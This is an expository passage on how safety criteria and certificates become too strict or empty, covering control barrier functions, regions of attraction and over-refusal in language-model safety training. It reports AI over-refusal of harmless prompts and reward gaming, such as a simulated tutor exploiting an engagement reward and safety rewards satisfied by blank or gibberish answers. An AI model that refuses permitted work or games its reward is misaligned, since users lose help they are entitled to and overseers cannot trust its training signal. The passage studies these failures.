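Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained a network to produce matching outputs for two altered copies of one image, such as two different crops. A network that gives the same output for every image matches perfectly, so this useless solution has the lowest possible loss. Chen and He avoided it with a "stop-gradient", which treats one of the two outputs as a fixed target at each step and adjusts the network only through the other. With the stop-gradient, a simple classifier using the network's outputs correctly identified 67.7% of test images. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories.

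Both runs used the same network and loss, so the difference comes from the update rule rather than from the existence of a degenerate minimum. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced a related method, points out that the method's updates do not follow the slope of its loss, so there is no prior reason to expect them to end at the minimum. This is less reassuring for safety criteria than for image networks, because training that adjusts every part of a criterion to reduce a violation count resembles the run that collapsed.

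The starting point of training also matters. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers that all fitted their training examples perfectly. A network that started from random weights classified 84.8% of new images correctly, but one that had first learned random labels managed only 56.0%. When the researchers added varied copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, the starting point made little difference, with accuracies of 94.7% and 94.2%.

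The threshold filter shows why a safety criterion could have the same problem. In a finite training set, some harmful request has the lowest score, and every threshold below that score gives zero violations. Training that starts with a high threshold and lowers it can stop at the first threshold with zero violations, which is the most permissive of them. Training that starts from blanket refusal already has zero violations, so nothing in the objective pushes the threshold up. An overcautious model fine-tuned on violations alone is therefore likely to stay overcautious.

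Training can also drift toward the degenerate solution without reaching it. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope of the loss. If it lowers only the filter's miss rate, ignoring false blocks, the slope at a threshold of −1.3 is about 140 times smaller than at a threshold of 1. The threshold keeps falling, but so slowly that an ordinary training run would produce an over-conservative filter rather than one that blocks everything. Language models show a milder drift. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that the refusal probability for normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of one model's safety training. It attributes this to similarity between prompts, which lets what the model learns about toxic prompts affect its responses to normal ones. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) suggests that blanket refusal may also be easier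 to learn than a separate response to each prompt.

So the last premise holds under only some training procedures, and the objective alone is not enough to establish it. The argument is a good reason to check for a degenerate criterion, but not enough to conclude that training will produce one.

### The ratchet argument

A criterion can also become too strict through a series of repairs, even if no single objective favours strictness. The ratchet argument is that people tighten the rule after each failure they discover, and nothing leads them to loosen it.

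The argument depends on which errors people see. A miss may injure somebody and start an investigation. A false block usually leaves no trace, because the harmless action never happens. Data collection can have the same bias. *TraCeS* (2025), which describes a method for learning constraints from labelled behaviour, notes that developers can gather labels after deployment, for example when they identify failures. If they collect labels only then, the data will contain many examples of behaviour to forbid and few of behaviour to allow.

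Suppose that harmful requests to the threshold filter have a mean score of 2, and that whenever one gets through, the operator lowers the threshold just enough to block it and never raises it again. The threshold then follows the lowest harmful score seen so far.

| Harmful requests so far | Typical threshold | Harmless requests blocked | k that would justify this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 32% | 3 |
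| 100 | −0.51 | 69% | 20 |
| 1,000 | −1.24 | 89% | 88 |

Each repair looks reasonable because it blocks a harmful request. But after a thousand harmful requests, the operator is acting as if the weight k were 88. Nobody chose that value, and the operator could have rejected it if somebody had proposed it at the start.

Like the procedure that learned from the careful driver, Scobee and Sastry's method adds one constraint at a time and never removes any. It stops when another constraint would improve the fit to the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. In their simulated grid, a lower threshold led to more false constraints, and more demonstrations led to fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the constraints could fit the demonstrations very closely even though many of them were false. Adding constraints this way does little harm if the method stops early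 enough, but a good fit doesn't show when it should stop.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that nothing loosens the rule. Users complain, and pilots press engineers to prevent nuisance warnings. Engineers can also build the loosening into training. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a critic, a search procedure that repeatedly finds the worst failure of a safe set so that the learner can repair it. These repairs alone would only tighten the rule, but the method also rewards a larger safe set. In a simple simulation of a cart carrying a pole, the learned set reached 95% of the largest possible volume.

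*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) uses a constraint for the same purpose. Steering vectors are directions that an operator adds to a language model's internal activity to change its behaviour, and they can weaken its refusals as a side effect. The paper's method tries to identify and remove the part of the vector that weakens refusals. The safety part of the objective keeps improving as the model refuses more harmful prompts, even past its original level, so on its own it would favour ever more refusal. Li and Kasneci therefore require that refusals of benign prompts do not rise above the level of the unsteered model. Training enforces this requirement through a multiplier that rises while the model breaks it and falls while the model meets it. On one model, the success rate of attacks fell from 35.0% with the original vector to 15.7% with the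 modified one, below the 24.5% of the unsteered model, and Li and Kasneci report little effect on false refusals.

A repair does not have to tighten the rule. The filter's operator could use each missed request to improve the scoring, which would separate the two groups' scores further and might allow a higher threshold. The ratchet argument is therefore strongest where people can only add prohibitions or move a threshold, and where nobody records what the rule blocked. It is weak where developers retrain on both kinds of error.

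### Goodhart's law and gaming a fixed specification

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, says that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A violation count that produces an empty criterion is an instance of this, but the law covers several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished:

- **Regressional:** the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly luck or error.
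- **Extremal:** optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together without the one causing the other, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal.
- **Adversarial:** somebody manipulates the measure.

The empty criterion is mainly an extremal case of Goodhart's law. Among filters that allow most harmless requests, one that misses fewer harmful requests may well be better, but this no longer holds among filters that block nearly everything. The empty criterion is not a regressional case, because the violation count need not contain any error. An empty criterion has zero violations, so counting them more accurately would not help.

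*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy independent of it, M = G + ξ. It finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, and a strong one when extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and show that dependence can matter a great deal. It matters for safety criteria because, if the goal is usefulness minus harm and the measure is only minus harm, the discrepancy is the missing usefulness, which is part of the goal.

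Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect weak if optimising the measure keeps the goal below its maximum, and strong if it drives the goal to its minimum. Pushing the filter's miss rate to zero is a weak case when k is above 1, because allowing everything would be worse than blocking everything. When k is 1 or less, the case is strong, because no threshold is worse than blocking everything. Whether the case is weak or strong therefore depends on how much harm the filter prevents.

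Goodhart's law also covers agents that game a fixed specification, but in that case the agent's behaviour changes and the specification does not. *MC-CPO* (2026) describes a simulated tutor that was rewarded for engagement during training. Without constraints, the tutor learned to choose an exploitative action almost every time. It received a reward of 0.999, out of a maximum of about 1, and broke the teaching constraints in nearly every episode. With the constraints built into training, it almost stopped choosing that action and received 0.600, about what a safe tutor should receive in that simulation. Something similar can happen when the fixed specification is itself a trained model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a scoring model that has learned to associate long answers with good ones, so a language model trained against it writes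 longer answers that are no better.

The two problems need opposite repairs. The tutor's specification allowed too much, and adding a constraint fixed it. An empty criterion already forbids everything, so another prohibition cannot improve it, and will usually make an over-conservative criterion worse. The designer of either kind has to give the criterion credit for the safe things it allows, or require it to allow them. A developer who sees a model refuse harmless questions and penalises this as misbehaviour has to make sure that the penalty falls on the refusal.

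## Small and empty safe sets in learned control certificates

Engineers who train neural networks as control barrier functions have encountered empty safe sets in practice. Their field is a good test of the argument above because the training loss is a short formula and the laws of motion determine which states are safe. One can prove that a useless certificate minimizes the loss, then train a network and measure the size of its safe set.

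### The two conditions and the training loss

A control barrier function h certifies the states where it is zero or more, and the certificate is valid if h meets two conditions.

- **Sign condition:** h is negative at every state that breaks a rule, such as a collision.
- **Rate condition:** wherever h is zero or more, some input that the motors can deliver gives ḣ + ch ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and c is a positive constant.

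The rate condition makes the set forward invariant under a suitable controller because, at the edge of the set, where h is zero, it requires that some input can keep h from decreasing.

Motor limits cause most of the difficulty. If the motors had unlimited strength, a strong enough input would satisfy the rate condition wherever the input affects ḣ. Because real motors are limited, a set that appears safe can include states where no available input is strong enough.

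If h is negative everywhere, both conditions hold. The rate condition holds vacuously because it applies to no state.

Training replaces "every state" with a finite sample. So and colleagues start from a loss with one penalty for each condition (they use the opposite sign for h, which makes no difference to the argument):

loss = Σ max(0, ε + h) over sampled unsafe states + Σ max(0, −(ḣ + ch)) over all sampled states.

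Here ε is a small positive margin, and ḣ is the rate of change of h under a given controller. No term requires h to be positive anywhere. But the simplest empty certificate, h = −1 at every state, does not reach zero loss, because the rate penalty applies to all sampled states, including those outside the certified set, and equals c at each of them. For an empty certificate to reach zero loss, h must increase fast enough under the controller at every sampled state.

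### A certificate with zero loss and no safe states

Suppose a cart on a rail must stay within one metre of the middle. Its controller drives it back at a speed equal to its distance x from the middle, so ẋ = −x. We compare two candidates with c = 1.

| | h = 0.9 − x² | h = −x² − d |
|---|---|---|
| Value of h beyond one metre | below −0.1 | below −1 |
| Value of ḣ + ch | x² + 0.9 | x² − d |
| Certified safe set | within 0.95 metres of the middle | empty |

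The left-hand candidate is valid and certifies 95% of the permitted rail. The right-hand one certifies nothing for any positive d, yet it incurs a penalty from the rate term only where x² is less than d. If d is 10⁻⁸, those points all lie within a tenth of a millimetre of the middle. A thousand random samples between −2 and 2 metres would all miss that stretch about 95% of the time, and both candidates would then have a loss of exactly zero. Even if a sample landed there, the penalty would be at most 10⁻⁸.

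So and colleagues give the general version. It starts from a control Lyapunov function W, which is zero at a rest point, positive elsewhere, and shrinks at a rate of at least ĉW under some input. If ĉ is greater than c, then h = −W − d gives

ḣ + ch ≥ (ĉ − c)W − cd.

This is zero or more wherever W is at least cd/(ĉ − c). They describe the loss as zero for every small enough d. Strictly, that requires every sample to be far enough from the rest point, but reducing d makes the region that samples must avoid as small as one likes.

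The construction proves that the empty solution exists, but not that training finds it. *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) gives direct evidence on whether training does. Its networks satisfy the sign condition by design, and in one comparison they were trained on the rate penalty alone. The two test systems were an object moving along a line among obstacles, with limited acceleration, and a simulated aircraft with seven state variables. In this table, volume is the share of the slightly smoothed constraint set (the states that currently break no rule) that the learned safe set covers.

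| Training method | Mean violation, object on a line | Volume | Mean violation, aircraft | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate penalty alone | 0.00008 | 0% | 0.0003 | 0.0008% |
| Manda and colleagues' full method | 0.011 | 62% | 0.081 | 70% |
| An earlier method with a volume term | 0.177 | 100% | 0.240 | 58% |

The rate penalty alone gave the fewest violations by a factor of more than 100 on both systems, but it certified nothing or almost nothing as safe. Anyone choosing by violation count would have picked it. These results come from one research group and one network design, but they show that ordinary training can end in the degenerate solution, which was the argument's least certain premise.

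The 62% of the constraint set may be close to the most that any certificate could allow, because an object that can brake at only 1 unit cannot stop in time from at least 40% of the states in an empty box of that size. By the same calculation, the 100% in the bottom row almost certainly includes states from which a crash is inevitable.

### A hand-built certificate that forbids all approach

Hand-built certificates can also be far too strict. Suppose an object is at distance p from a wall and has velocity v, which is negative towards the wall. This system, called a double integrator, must keep p ≥ 0 with an acceleration between −1 and 1.

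A standard choice for such systems is h = v + αp, which allows an approach speed of up to α times the distance. As So and colleagues point out, this is valid only if α is zero, because the allowed speed grows in proportion to distance, while the speed from which the object can still stop grows only with the square root of distance. With α = 1, an object 8 metres away may approach at 8 metres per second, but it would need 32 metres to stop. The highest safe speed at 8 metres is 4 metres per second. For any positive α, the formula allows too much speed at every distance beyond 2/α², so a smaller α only moves the problem further out.

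With α = 0, the certificate forbids any movement towards the wall, however slow and from however far away. To see the cost, take positions from 0 to 2 and velocities from −2 to 2, a box of area 8. The true safe set is v ≥ −√(2p). It contains the half of the box with v ≥ 0, which has area 4, and below that an area of

∫₀² √(2p) dp = 8/3.

The safe states total 20/3, or 83% of the box. The certified set is only the upper half, or 50%, so the certificate excludes 8/3, or 40% of the safe states.

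Part of this loss comes from using one formula for every distance. An engineer who knew the object could never be more than 2 metres from the wall could use α = 0.71 and lose only 19% of the safe states. The rest comes from the shape of the formula, because a straight line can't follow the curve of the true boundary. People train neural networks for this job, despite the risk of an empty set, because they can fit that curve.

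### Labelling some states as safe

The most common remedy adds a penalty of max(0, −h) at states labelled safe. The empty certificate then has a positive loss as long as at least one state is labelled, but choosing which states to label is difficult.

If too many states are labelled safe, no valid certificate can satisfy all the labels. For example, an object 1 metre from a wall and approaching it at 1.5 metres per second will hit the wall, because it needs 1.125 metres to stop at full braking. If that state is labelled safe, the trained certificate must either contradict the label or violate one of the conditions. In an example from So and colleagues, the network keeps the labelled states and violates the rate condition, so its certified set is larger than the true safe set. If too few states are labelled safe, training can produce a valid certificate that covers little more than those states.

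Some earlier researchers labelled the system's starting states safe. Others simulated a controller for a fixed number of steps and labelled a state safe if it led to no accident in that time, which mislabels states that lead to an accident later. An object 10 metres from the wall and approaching at 5 metres per second will crash after about 2.8 seconds even at full braking, but a two-second simulation would label it safe. Reachability analysis can compute the largest correct set of labels by working backwards from the collisions. But it already yields a barrier function, so there would be no need to train one, and it becomes impractical for systems with more than about five state variables.

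Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, start instead from a hand-built certificate that is valid but too strict, and train a network to correct it. In one test, the speed limit was 3 but the hand-built certificate allowed only 2. To collect data, they simulate what would happen next and record any accident. A slower, more careful controller takes over before the accident can happen in the system being trained. Most of the data may then be safe, so the network could score well by calling every state safe. They guard against this by penalizing the size of the correction, which keeps the corrected certificate close to the original where nothing justifies a change. The penalty can also prevent larger changes that would be correct, so they drop it when the data are balanced.

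Labels work better when they impose modest requirements. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) requires h to be at least 0.001 throughout a set of starting states and at most -0.001 in the unsafe set. Because h is continuous, the certified set also includes states near each starting state. These requirements guarantee that the system may start where its users want, but they don't determine how much further the certified set extends.

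A zero loss on samples also leaves the gaps between samples unchecked. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes bounds over whole regions instead of checking individual states, so a total loss of zero proves the certificate valid. This would rule out the trick with the cart, where the violation lay in a stretch too small to sample. But a certificate could still pass with a safe set that covers little more than the starting states.

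### An anchor state and a volume term

*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, the paper behind the learner and critic described earlier, prevents an empty set through the design of the function itself. Let r(x) be a score that is zero or less when a state obeys the rules. The paper replaces it with

r*(x) = r(x) + (N(x) − N(a))²,

where N is a neural network and a is the anchor state. For a drone balancing a pendulum, the anchor is the drone level and at rest with the pendulum upright. At the anchor the squared term is zero whatever the network has learned, so the anchor stays in the set. Everywhere else the squared term can only raise the score, so the network can shrink the permitted region but never add a forbidden state to it.

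An anchor guarantees only that the certified set contains the anchor itself, and a set barely larger than one state would be nearly as useless as an empty one. The method therefore adds a volume term to the loss, which applies a smooth step function to the scores of sampled states and sums the results. The function is steepest near the set's boundary, so training reduces the loss most by bringing in states just outside it. The researchers tested the term's weight on the drone-and-pendulum system, which has ten state variables, and chose sets with similar violation losses.

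| Weight of volume term | Safe set as share of the whole domain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0057% |
| 10 | 0.0084% |
| 50 | 0.0134% |
| 200 | 0.0191% |

The largest weight more than tripled the volume. The percentages are small because the set has ten dimensions. A box that covers 42.5% of the range of every variable has about 0.019% of the total volume, and one that covers 38% has about 0.006%. This increase is therefore equivalent to widening the set by about 13% in each direction, which is a useful but more modest gain. The researchers did not compare these volumes with that of the largest possible set, as they did for the cart and pole, where their set reached 95% of the largest possible volume.

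So and colleagues object that the volume term is never zero, even for the largest valid certificate. If the term is weighted heavily enough, optimization will therefore add volume even when this causes violations, and the method gives no way to identify the right weight. The comparison on the drone and pendulum shows that volume can be misleading when the violations differ.

| Certificate | Boundary states where the motors are strong enough | Simulated runs that stayed in the set | Volume relative to the learned set |
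|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with anchor and volume term | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 53.87 |
| Safe predictive controller | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set is about 54 times larger, but a fifth of the runs that started in it left it. One reason is that its formula doesn't limit the angular speed of an upright pendulum, though a pendulum swinging fast enough will topple a moment later. The safe predictive controller plans ahead at each step and must end each plan in a small region known to be safe. It was as reliable as the learned certificate, but its safe set could only grow outwards from that region and was about a twelfth of the size.

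In one cross-section, however, the predictive controller's set was larger than the learned one. The paper concludes that the learned set could have been larger there. It calls its volume term imperfect because the term acts only at scattered points and can leave parts of the boundary unmoved.

An experiment by Manda and colleagues supports the objection. They compared their own method with this earlier one, which has a volume term. In the task with the object among obstacles, the earlier method certified the entire constraint set and had about 16 times the violations of theirs. The test was not entirely fair to it, because they ran all methods with their own network design, which has no anchor. Still, this is the kind of error one would expect when the reward for volume outweighs the penalty for violations.

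### The value function of a policy

A method proposed by So and colleagues avoids both labels and volume terms. It starts with any controller, which they call a policy, and a margin m(x) that is positive when the state x obeys the rules and negative when it breaks them. V(x) is then the lowest margin the system reaches if it starts at x and follows the policy forever.

This V is a valid barrier function for any policy. V can't exceed the current margin, so it is negative wherever the system breaks a rule, as the sign condition requires. As the system moves, it leaves states behind, so the lowest margin still ahead can rise but never fall. The policy therefore always satisfies the rate condition inside the certified set, which consists of the states from which the policy stays safe.

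The size of the set then depends on the policy. In the example of the object and the wall, coasting at constant speed is safe only if the object is not approaching the wall, so this policy yields the 50% set from before. Accelerating away from the wall at full strength is safe whenever the object can stop before hitting it, so this policy yields the full 83%. A policy that always ends in a crash yields an empty set, which is accurate for that policy.

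A poor policy can be improved by using the learned V as a safety filter and taking the filtered controller as the next policy. In theory, each new safe set is at least as large as the previous one. On a double integrator, two rounds covered almost the whole true safe set. In a simulation of two quadcopters that had to stay near each other and avoid a moving obstacle, the filter left 90% fewer unsafe states than the next best method. For a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, the method also found a much larger safe region than the other methods tested, though the published comparison shows only a two-dimensional slice.

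Learning V brings back the degenerate solution in another form. Nobody can simulate forever, so training uses a recursive equation:

V(now) = the smaller of (lowest margin in the next T seconds) and V(T seconds from now).

The true V satisfies this equation, but so does V = −10 at every state, if every margin is above −10. The smaller of any margin and −10 is then −10, so a network that outputs −10 everywhere has zero loss even though it classifies every state as unsafe.

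Discounting removes the constant solution because each update mixes the later value with the margins that the system passes through on the way, rather than carrying the later value back unchanged. Suppose the margins are all 1 and the later value has weight 0.9. A network that outputs −10 everywhere then gets the target 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9. If it learns that value, its next target is −7.91, and after 23 such updates the value is positive.

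A discounted V, however, no longer satisfies the rate condition. Discounting reduces the weight of distant accidents, and with full discounting V equals the current margin, which would classify a full-speed approach to a wall as safe. To avoid this, So and colleagues begin with some discounting and gradually reduce it to zero. The constant solution then becomes possible again, but by that point the network should be close to the right answer.

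Manda and colleagues' full method uses a related equation that does not depend on a policy. At each state, the margin minus h and the largest value of ḣ + ch that any available input can achieve must both be nonnegative, and at least one must be zero. If both are positive, the certificate is stricter than necessary, so the loss penalises excess caution as well as danger. The exact solution gives the largest safe set, but a learned solution can still approximate it badly, as the remaining violations in their results show.

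None of these methods proves that the network it produces is valid. As So and colleagues stress, they can claim no safety guarantee without a separate verification step, and an inaccurate model of the vehicle can make even a well-trained filter unsafe. Verification has to check the rate condition throughout the certified set, either with tools that bound a neural network's outputs over whole regions or with samples dense enough to support a bound.

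### Small regions of attraction

Engineers who want a system to settle at a rest point have a similar problem. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system eventually settles there. To certify part of this region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the rest point, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the system moves. If these conditions hold throughout the set where V is below some level, and the system can't leave that set, every trajectory that starts there settles at the rest point. A tiny set around the rest point can meet these conditions, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a drone that a gust of wind has tipped over, because its state is outside the set.

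The choice of training samples can make the region shrink. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that samples from outside the current region shrink it towards the rest point, while samples from inside do not enlarge it. Random sampling gives a mix of inside and outside samples in two dimensions, but in higher dimensions almost all samples fall outside. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, even their final region filled less than 1% of the training domain.

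They therefore draw half of each batch from inside the current estimate and half from far outside it. They also enlarge the training domain to follow trajectories that return to rest, and train V to resemble a function from Zubov's theorem whose value is below 1 on exactly the true region of attraction. A later stage searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition and trains on those. When they replaced their sampling with random sampling on the cart and pole, every run failed.

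| System | State variables | Best earlier volume | Li and colleagues | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | formal proof |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 24 | 122 | formal proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | formal proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search for counterexamples |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulated trajectories |

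The roughly 150,000-fold gain on the planar quadrotor is equivalent to widening the region about sevenfold in each of six dimensions. That is still a large improvement, but the evidence gets weaker as the systems get bigger. For the planar quadrotor, a formal proof shows only that trajectories never leave a smaller inner set. For the full quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories all reached the rest point, but the researchers could still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

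Each method in the comparison also trains its own controller along with its certificate, so a larger region may come partly from a controller that can recover from more states, rather than only from a certificate that covers more of them. And the earlier methods worked with discrete time steps, while Li and colleagues' systems run continuously.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compared types of network on two systems, each with two state variables. Their results show how a certified region can be small even when verification succeeds at every state checked. For a pendulum, they verified that the Lyapunov function V decreases throughout a square of area 576, apart from a small neighbourhood of the rest point. A trajectory that starts in the square might still leave it, so the certified region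 has to be a level set of V that fits inside the square. A long, thin level set reaches one edge while most of the square is still outside it. An ordinary network certified an area of 40 on average, or 7% of the square.

A structured network that keeps V between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the rest point, and so prevents very elongated level sets, certified an average area of 132. Extending the verified square outwards in rings until verification failed, without any retraining, raised the average to 821 for the structured network and 194 for the ordinary one. The trained networks had already supported these larger certificates, but the original square was too small to show them. A separate single run with the two multiples closer together reached an area of 1,511.

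Even that result reflects the methods more than the pendulum, because the motor can produce about eight times the torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum at its worst angle, so some controller could bring it upright from any state. The neural networks did worse than a plain quadratic formula on a path-tracking vehicle, where the formula certified 55.8 after the extension, compared with 24.2 for the best type of network.

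### How much recent certificates allow

Small barrier functions can now be formally verified and still cover most of the safe region. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained piecewise-linear networks and verified every linear piece that touches the boundary of the certified set. The certificates covered 84% to 92% of the safe region for an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, with three state variables, and almost 99% for a spacecraft docking problem with six. The training loss included labelled starting states as well as violations.

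The size of the network limited what could be verified. For the spacecraft, a network with four layers of 8 units had 6,371 boundary pieces, and one with two layers of 16 had too many to verify in the available time. A regularizer that favours fewer pieces cut the 6,371 to 627 with no loss of coverage. In one of the aircraft networks, though, the strongest regularization reduced coverage by about 6%, so favouring easily verified certificates can also make them stricter.

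Empty safe sets still appear in recent comparisons. *VertexCBF* (2026) reports the share of states that a network classifies as safe and that also pass validation. On a drone moving vertically, its own method reached 58%, and two comparison methods reached 35% and 0%. The table gives no false-safe rate for the method at 0%, which is consistent with it classifying no states as safe, since the rate would then be undefined. On an inverted pendulum the three shares were 22%, 8% and 0%, but the method at 0% had a false-safe rate of 100%, meaning that every state it classified as safe failed validation. The share of states both classified as safe and validated reveals either fault, while a false-safe rate alone would miss the empty set.

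A certificate can also be enlarged or shrunk after training. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) computes several certificates with different values of the rate constant and takes the union of their safe sets. The union is safe because a system that starts in any one of the sets can stay in that set. Taking the union requires no further optimisation, since the method computes all the certificates anyway, but if one set already contains the others, the union is no larger than that set.

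*ConDR* (2026) instead learns which states lead unavoidably to danger, and proves that shifting the learned function after training can make the predicted danger zone contain the true one. This corrects errors that would otherwise make the certificate too weak. But the shift is the same operation as subtracting d in the cart example, so if the network's largest error exceeds the highest value of h, a shift large enough to cover the error removes every state from the safe set.

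Most of these volumes compare one method with another, and a method can certify a larger set than the others while still missing most of the safe states. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes inner and outer approximations of the largest safe set for systems whose model is partly a neural network. The outer approximation contains the largest safe set, so it limits how much a valid certificate can be missing, even when the exact set can't be computed. If the outer approximation has a volume of 10 and a valid certificate has a volume of 8, the certificate covers at least 80% of the states that any controller could keep safe.

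## How safety training teaches language models to refuse too much

A language model's safety criterion is built into its weights, so an engineer can't inspect it as a separate function, as they could a control certificate. The same weights produce both refusals and answers, which means that training that changes how the model treats a request for a weapon can also change how it treats a request for a recipe.

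### How a model learns to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model requests paired with the responses they want, and training makes each response more likely after its request. Harmful requests are paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, yet the trained model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. One reason so few refusals can have this effect is that a model writes its response a piece at a time, so a response that opens with "I'm sorry" will usually continue as a refusal.

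In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a scoring program, often another language model, rates them. Training then makes the responses that scored above average more likely.

Suppose the score measures only harmlessness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The model could give careful safety advice, which the scoring program rates 1 in 95% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, for an average of 0.97. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" scores 1 every time. Training therefore favours the refusal, although the advice is far more useful. Once the model always refuses, all its responses get the same score and none is above average, so the reward doesn't push the model back towards giving advice.

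The safety reward in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* gives a perfect score to any response whose highest harm rating is below 0.1. A stock refusal qualifies, but so would a blank response or an irrelevant one, such as answering a question about petrol bombs by saying that cocktails are sweet. The researchers also tested a Mistral model that had been given a different kind of safety training and found that it often produced gibberish.

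Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in 2022, when its assistant learned to be evasive because the people rating its responses favored evasive answers to harmful requests. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, the company's researchers trained an assistant to explain its objections instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this line of work as mixing or reweighting the signals for helpfulness and harmlessness.

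### What happens when the reward leaves out usefulness

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* describes early training runs in which a model learned to refuse too much. The researchers were teaching the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to reason before answering. They trained it only on harmful prompts and rewarded only the safety of its answers. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous prompts too. In mathematics training, better results usually come with longer reasoning, so the shorter responses suggest that this model had stopped considering the content of each prompt.

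Few developers would train on harmful prompts alone. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic reward on two larger models. It used Jev, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a response is harmful or that it is a refusal. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability of harm. On all the others, it was one minus the probability of a refusal. This discouraged the models from refusing every prompt, but it gave no credit for a good answer. A second version added a helpfulness score on the borderline and ordinary prompts.

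The table gives results for two training runs of each version. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's on ordinary instructions. The last column covers harmless prompts that look harmful, from the hard part of OR-Bench.

| Model and reward | Mean answer length (tokens) | Win rate | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
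| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 444 | 50% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| without helpfulness score | 183, 283 | 22.7%, 34.1% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| with helpfulness score | 316, 307 | 59.4%, 53.2% | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 432 | 50% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| without helpfulness score | 171, 221 | 16.8%, 19.7% | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| with helpfulness score | 301, 297 | 44.1%, 46.5% | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

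Without the helpfulness score, answers to ordinary instructions shrank to between 40% and 64% of their original length, and the judge usually preferred the original model's answers. This is expected, because a brief answer is harmless and isn't a refusal, so a longer and better one could earn no extra reward. Penalising refusals stopped the model from scoring well by refusing, but it could still score well with brief, less helpful answers.

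The helpfulness score restored much of the length and most of the quality, but it did not reliably reduce over-refusal. Models trained with it refused harmless prompts more often in three of the four comparisons. Two runs per version are too few to show that the score causes refusals, especially since Lee and colleagues found that results often varied more over the course of one run than between rewards. Still, developers can't assume that adding a helpfulness score will fix over-refusal.

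The program that scores the responses can be overcautious too. In another version, Lee and colleagues sent the responses that Jev was unsure about to a second judge, GPT-4o-mini. In a sample of 31 harmless responses of this kind, GPT-4o-mini called 58% harmful. With this second judge, Llama refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 25.6% and 15.7%, with no clear gain in safety. Qwen's refusals rose in one run and fell in the other. The Llama result would make sense if the judge's false alarms penalise harmless answers and so make refusal the safest choice.

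### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A reward for harmlessness explains why a model refuses harmful requests, but not why it also refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process when no training example called for that refusal. Researchers have offered explanations based on how similar harmful and harmless prompts look to the model, on the wording of the harmful examples, and on the refusals themselves.

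**Similarity between prompts.** A training step on one prompt changes the model's weights, and so slightly changes its responses to every other prompt. For each prompt there is a direction, the gradient, in which a change to the weights affects the model's output most. If the gradients of two prompts point the same way, a step that changes one output also changes the other. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the other output. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* expresses this as

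ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where x is the prompt in the training step, x′ is some other prompt, and K measures the overlap between their gradients.

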